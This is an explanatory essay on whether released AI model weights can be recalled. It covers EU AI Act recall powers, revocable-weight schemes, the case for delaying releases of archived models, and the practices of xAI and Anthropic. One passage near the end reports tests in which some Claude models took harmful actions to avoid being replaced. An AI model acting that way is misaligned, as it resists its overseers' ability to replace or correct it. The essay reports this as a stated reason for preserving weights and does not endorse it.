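The European Union's AI Act provides for recalls. The law is the Union's main set of rules on artificial intelligence, and its Article 93 concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the Union's executive, may ask the company or other body that provides such a model to do any of three things, where "necessary and appropriate". The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, lists them as follows:

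- comply with the Act's obligations for these models;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about harm on a European scale;
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Only the second measure requires an evaluation. As the text is written, the Commission could ask for a recall without one, though it would still have to justify the request as necessary and appropriate. It may discuss the problem with the provider first. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

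The meaning of restricting or withdrawing an open-weight model is fairly clear. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces a definition under which making a model available on the market includes supplying it for free as part of a commercial activity, so a company that gives away weights to promote its business is probably covered. The Commission could ask the company to delete the official download, which it could do within minutes.

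Recall is harder to interpret because the Act defines it only for AI systems, the finished products built around models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines it as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use. This definition fits downloaded weights poorly. A user could return the file and still keep a copy. Taking the file out of service requires the user's cooperation, and a developer can disable it only if the developer built in a way to do so before release.

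The word "aiming" makes the duty to recall a model easier to fulfil. On one reading, a developer has recalled its model if it makes a serious attempt, even if copies remain. It could warn the companies it knows are using the model, ask hosting sites to remove copies and publish checksums so that those sites can recognise them. Developers of popular models could not obey a rule that required them to remove every copy, but requiring only an attempt protects the public much less than the word "recall" suggests.

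Article 93 also addresses the provider, so it places no duty on anyone else who kept a copy. The introduction to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives providers facing such requests the procedural rights set out in a 2019 EU regulation on checking products for safety. This suggests that the drafters had in mind recalls of physical products such as toys or cars. The owner of a recalled car can't keep a perfect copy of it, but someone who downloaded model weights can.

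### Proposals for weights that a developer could revoke

A recall would achieve more if the developer could disable downloaded copies. The simplest proposal is a licence that expires. A company that fears a lawsuit would stop using the model on the expiry date, but the file would still work, and people who meant to misuse the model would have little reason to comply.

Other proposals tie the weights to particular hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to do this. In the first, the developer distributes encrypted weights, which a computer can decrypt only inside a sealed part of its processor, after proving that it is running approved software. In a 2024 list of 167 security measures, RAND, an American research institute, recommends this for protecting weights. The developer could in principle revoke such a model by requiring each computer to request permission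 regularly and then refusing.

That would make recall possible but give up much of what makes open weights attractive. Users would need approved hardware and the developer's permission for each use, almost as if the developer were running the model for them. It would also fail permanently if anyone extracted the decrypted weights, because they could then share them as an ordinary file.

In the second, the model works properly only on one particular chip, identified by tiny physical differences that no manufacturer can reproduce. A copy of the file won't work properly on another machine, but the original machine can keep using it indefinitely unless the developer adds some other control. In the third, the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into a chip. A developer could count these chips and ask for them back, as in an ordinary product recall, but it would be selling hardware, and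 nobody could download the model.

A lock can also be built into the weights themselves, without special hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes holding back a small set of a model's most influential weights as an access key. The model performs poorly until the key is restored, which returns it to full accuracy. The developer can also update the model by changing only the key, so the rest of the file stays locked. This could make a stolen file much less useful, but the developer couldn't take the model back from an authorised user who had saved both the file and the key.

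*Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses a related method, Deep-Lock, which might prevent anyone without a decryption key from modifying a model. It recommends more research on such safeguards but calls them "early-stage and technically demanding".

The formal theory of these schemes also doesn't provide for revocation. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) defines a scheme as five procedures, none of which cancels a release. Train produces the original weights, Run uses them, and KGen creates any secret keys. Release transforms the original weights into the version that the public receives, and Run′ uses that version. The definition lets researchers state exactly how closely the public version must match the original and what an attacker must be unable to learn from it. The schemes it describes aim to limit what people receive at release rather than change what they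 have later.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took the idea of limiting the original release further, proposing that developers remove dangerous material from the data before training so that the model never learns it. The paper cites earlier research which found that later training often adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring the hidden abilities back. Safeguards added at the end are therefore easier to undo. Filtering the data is no more reversible than any other choice about a published model, but the developer does it while it still has the only copy of the model.

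## Releasing archived weights after a delay when release is final

A developer that holds the only copy of an old model can keep it closed for some years and publish it later, as governments do with secret papers. Nobody can recall weights once they have spread, which seems a good reason to check them more strictly than an archive checks paper, or to wait longer. The history of the withdrawn records only partly supports this.

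### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who releases material on a large scale will release some of it by mistake.
2. An archive can repair some of its mistakes by taking the record off the shelf.
3. A developer can't repair a mistake this way once people have copied the weights.
4. Stricter review, or a longer wait, would prevent more harm than it costs.

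If all four are true, a developer should be more careful with weights than an archive should be with equally dangerous records. Being unable to undo a mistake justifies the extra care only if that care works.

The mistakes at the National Archives had a lot to do with scale, since agencies declassified over a billion pages, many of them unread. A developer with twenty retired models could spend months testing each one, so the archives' error rates are a poor guide to how often it would make mistakes. It would have the archives' problem only if it released every model automatically at a fixed age, as Clinton's 1995 order did with paper records.

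In another way, a model is harder to review than a page, because what it can do depends on who uses it, what software they connect it to and whether they train it further. Testers won't test for a misuse they haven't thought of, much as Air Force reviewers missed references to intelligence methods they didn't know about. So developers will make mistakes too, though probably for different reasons.

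The premise about recall holds for nearly every model that people want and can run themselves. The premises about repair and the value of waiting are weaker.

### How much withdrawal repaired

Nobody measured how much harm the withdrawals of 1999 to 2006 prevented. The Information Security Oversight Office thought some of the records would clearly have put national security at greater risk if an adversary had obtained them. Removing such a record before anyone copied it may have prevented harm. But the office also described many cases in which withdrawing a record that deserved secrecy "did little to mitigate the potential damage", especially if someone had published it elsewhere.

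Much of the effort had little to do with undoing mistaken releases. About 60 percent of the records were withdrawn because they might concern another agency, which had not yet decided whether they contained secrets. Many of the rest turned out to be harmless.

The drafters of the 1995 order expected mistakes but still made authorised releases final. They relied on two safeguards, the age of the papers and exemptions for the most sensitive files. The largest declassification in American history therefore went ahead with only a limited right to take records back. A developer could adopt the same safeguards by waiting before it publishes most of its models and never publishing the few it considers most dangerous.

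### Whether old models stay dangerous

Waiting makes a release safer if, by then, anyone can already download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests of ability. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at about three months.

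The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* argues that the overall gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, although it acknowledges that poor hosting of the open models may have inflated the gap on private tests. Doubling Epoch's overall estimate of four months gives eight. Even then, a model kept closed for two years would usually be well behind the models already available when it was released.

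An old model is also hard to run. Grok 2, a 2024 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware lag the best models by a year or less. Someone with bad intentions and a home computer would therefore do better with a new small model than with an old large one.

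People can improve an old model after its release by training it further or connecting it to better software. They can do the same to newer models, so the old one becomes a special danger only if it has something the newer ones lack. We have little evidence on how far such improvements go. About a year after Grok 2's release, xAI's page listed 18 models that others had derived from it, ten of which were just compressed versions, and no hosting company on the site was running it. People who know how to improve a model presumably prefer to start from a better one.

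An old model could still have dangerous knowledge that newer open models lack. If developers of open models start removing such material from their training data, an unfiltered model from a closed archive might be the most useful one to someone planning an attack, even if it were worse at everything else. Comparing the models' general ability would miss this, so the archived model's developer would have to test it for dangerous knowledge directly.

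The lag also exists only because other companies keep publishing. If every developer waited two years, or governments restricted open weights, old models would stay ahead of the public alternatives for longer. Each company can also justify its release by pointing to someone else's, so freely available models become more capable without anyone deciding that they should. When a closure period based on the 2026 lag ends, the developer should therefore check again which models people can download.

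Some dangers shrink because defenders adapt. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per release. The developers had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users. If they shorten that gap, this ability becomes less useful in every model, old or new. Other dangers, such as instructions for making a poison, don't shrink this way.

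### How long to wait

Suppose, for example, that publishing a model today would do 10 units of expected harm, that this harm halves with each year the developer waits, and that the public loses 1 unit of research and use each year until release. If the developer publishes after *t* years, the total loss is 10/2^*t* + *t*. The last column shows the total if the developer could withdraw the model and undo 70 percent of the harm.

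| Years waited | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total if release is final | Total if withdrawal undoes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4 | 4.63 | 4.19 |

Waiting is worthwhile for three years if release is final, but for only one if withdrawal works this well. Another year removes half of the remaining harm at a loss of 1 unit, so it is worth waiting as long as the remaining harm is more than 2 units. Doubling the initial harm therefore adds exactly one year. A developer who can't tell whether the initial harm is 10 or 20 units only has to choose between waiting three years and waiting four.

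The 70 percent figure matters more, because withdrawal shortens the best wait to one year only if it undoes more than 60 percent of the harm. If it undoes less than 20 percent, the best wait is still three years, the same as for weights. Nobody knows the figure for the National Archives, but it was probably low for papers that researchers had photocopied or the State Department had printed. An archive releasing such papers had nearly as much reason to be careful before release as a developer has now.

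The result also depends on how fast the harm falls. If it never falls, the total rises with each year of delay, from 10 units for release now to 11 after one year and 12 after two. A one-year delay lowers the total only if the harm drops by more than 10 percent in that year.

The best wait is also shorter if the harm falls very fast. Suppose the harm stays at 10 units until an equally capable open model appears after four months, then drops permanently to 2. Waiting four months loses a third of a unit and avoids 8 units of harm, and waiting longer gains nothing. If the lag is eight months, the developer should wait eight months. If Epoch's lag is a fair guide to danger, waiting less than a year gets most of the benefit, and the case for waiting several years depends on dangers that the lag doesn't measure.

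Delay can be worthwhile even if the harm from release never falls, as long as the developer uses the time to test the model. Suppose the 10 units of harm represent a one-in-ten chance of 100 units, and a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the developer keeps it closed for good, and the public loses 20 units in total. The average loss is then 2.9 units, against 10 for immediate release. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, the average rises to about 7, which is still better.

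Irreversibility matters most because a developer who could undo a release could publish first and learn from what people did with the model. Microsoft learned how people were misusing VibeVoice only when it was too late to recall the copies.

The harm from delay also varies. The auditors wrote that "access delayed can equate to access denied", because researchers short of time often give up on a box if they have to wait several days for it. Someone comparing models for a study this year loses a lot from a three-year wait. But people who want a model for practical work lose less each year, because newer models make the old one less useful as well as less dangerous. The people who gain most from a late release are therefore mostly historians and researchers.

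### The case for releases that nobody can undo

The agencies' power to withdraw dangerous records also let them withdraw harmless ones, which they did in secret. Researchers discovered those withdrawals through Matthew Aid's photocopies, just as people later used web archives to discover that the State Department had deleted the Able Archer pages.

In this respect it is an advantage that nobody can recall published weights. Once thousands of people have copies, no developer, government or future owner of the company can delete the model for everyone or quietly replace it. Anyone who recorded the original file's checksum can show that another version has been changed.

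A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or alter it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its own platforms on 5 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail, so a researcher who had found a flaw in Opus 4.1 that July could no longer demonstrate it there. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models. A host could also alter a model without withdrawing it, for example by adding a filter, and a user who sees only the answers would struggle to prove the change.

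This matters most when someone has a reason to want a model gone. If people accused a model of giving harmful advice, investigators would want to test the version that gave it, and its owner might not want them to. A private copy would let them test it even if the owner objected.

Anthropic is far more open about retiring models than the National Archives was about withdrawing records in 2001. It names each model, gives at least 60 days' notice, and publishes the dates and a suggested replacement. But outsiders can't check whether the weights it keeps are those of the model people used.

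A developer could also deposit weights with several universities or archives instead of publishing them. These institutions would keep the weights closed and could confirm that the model still existed. This would limit the risk of misuse, which grows with the number of people who have the weights, and one independent copy is enough to protect against secret removal.

However, the National Archives' classified agreements are a reason to doubt such custodians. Aid could expose the programme because nobody had asked him to keep quiet. A university that holds weights under a contract with the developer might, like the archivists, be obliged to keep quiet.

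Publishing a checksum of the weights on the day they are archived would be an easier safeguard. The checksum reveals nothing useful about the weights, but once they are released, anyone can use it to check that the file is the one the developer deposited. Publishing it would not stop the developer from destroying the file.

Published weights can also be an incomplete record. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) explains that the company released the raw model from the end of its main training, before any adjustment for conversation. That model isn't the chatbot people talked to. To preserve the chatbot, a developer would also have to keep the adjusted version and the instructions and filters it ran with.

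The fact that release can't be undone is a stronger argument against publishing some models than others. The secret withdrawal of records in 2006 hampered historians and damaged trust, which was serious, but helping someone carry out a major attack would be much worse. If a model could give that kind of help, publishing its weights is more dangerous than relying on an archive that might be dishonest. Most retired models probably can't do anything that newer public models don't do better, so irreversibility matters little for them, and the value of independent copies is a good reason to publish.

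### What developers do with their old models

xAI has published old models after a delay. It released Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, five months after the model's main training ended. As Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted, the company distributed the 318-gigabyte file as a torrent, a method in which people who download a file pass pieces of it on to one another. xAI thus had little hope of controlling the copies from the first day.

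Grok 2 followed in August 2025. Its licence is stricter than Grok-1's Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the new terms forbid using the model to train other large AI models and require commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines. Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months (Alomar 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*).

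In February 2026, at the end of the six months, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). About a year after the original promise, Reddit users were complaining that the model was still closed, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. 0dev is an anonymous website and weak evidence on its own.

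According to TechBriefly, xAI's practice is to release the previous generation's weights once the newer one has stabilised. The closure period therefore depends on the company's product schedule, which may match the decline in danger fairly well, but only by accident. Researchers also have no release date they can rely on.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, but it has not promised to publish them. The promise, made in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), covers every model the company has released publicly and any model it puts to significant internal use from then on. It lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost step that ensured it was not "irreversibly closing any doors". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen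 at other AI companies.

Anthropic's stated reasons for preserving the weights of retired models include the drawbacks of retirement for users and researchers, and tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. The company also raised the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. These reasons have little to do with public archives, but Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript with the weights, so a future historian would have some context.

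Deleting weights is as final as publishing them, but a developer that keeps them closed can still do either later. Storage also costs little, so preservation is an easy choice while the developer is unsure. An ordinary archive is supposed to outlast the offices whose papers it holds, but Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights could end if the company does, and someone else would then have to decide what happens to the files.

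Supervised access is a middle course between publishing weights and locking them away. People can use the old model, but the developer keeps the weights and can refuse or cut off a user. Anthropic has done this with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic kept the model available to paying users of its website and to developers who request it, and meant to grant those requests liberally.

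In the worked example, if supervised access gives the public half the benefit of a full release and adds no harm of its own, the public loses half a unit for each year of delay instead of one. The best wait then rises from three years to four, and the total loss falls from 4.25 units to about 2.6, not counting the cost of running the model.

That cost is the practical obstacle, since it rises roughly in line with the number of models a company keeps running. Anthropic has not committed to keeping its other retired models available. Under supervised access, the developer also decides who may use the model and for how long, which is the power that the agencies misused. Researchers could rerun old experiments on Opus 3, but they couldn't examine or retrain the weights, and the company could still end their access.
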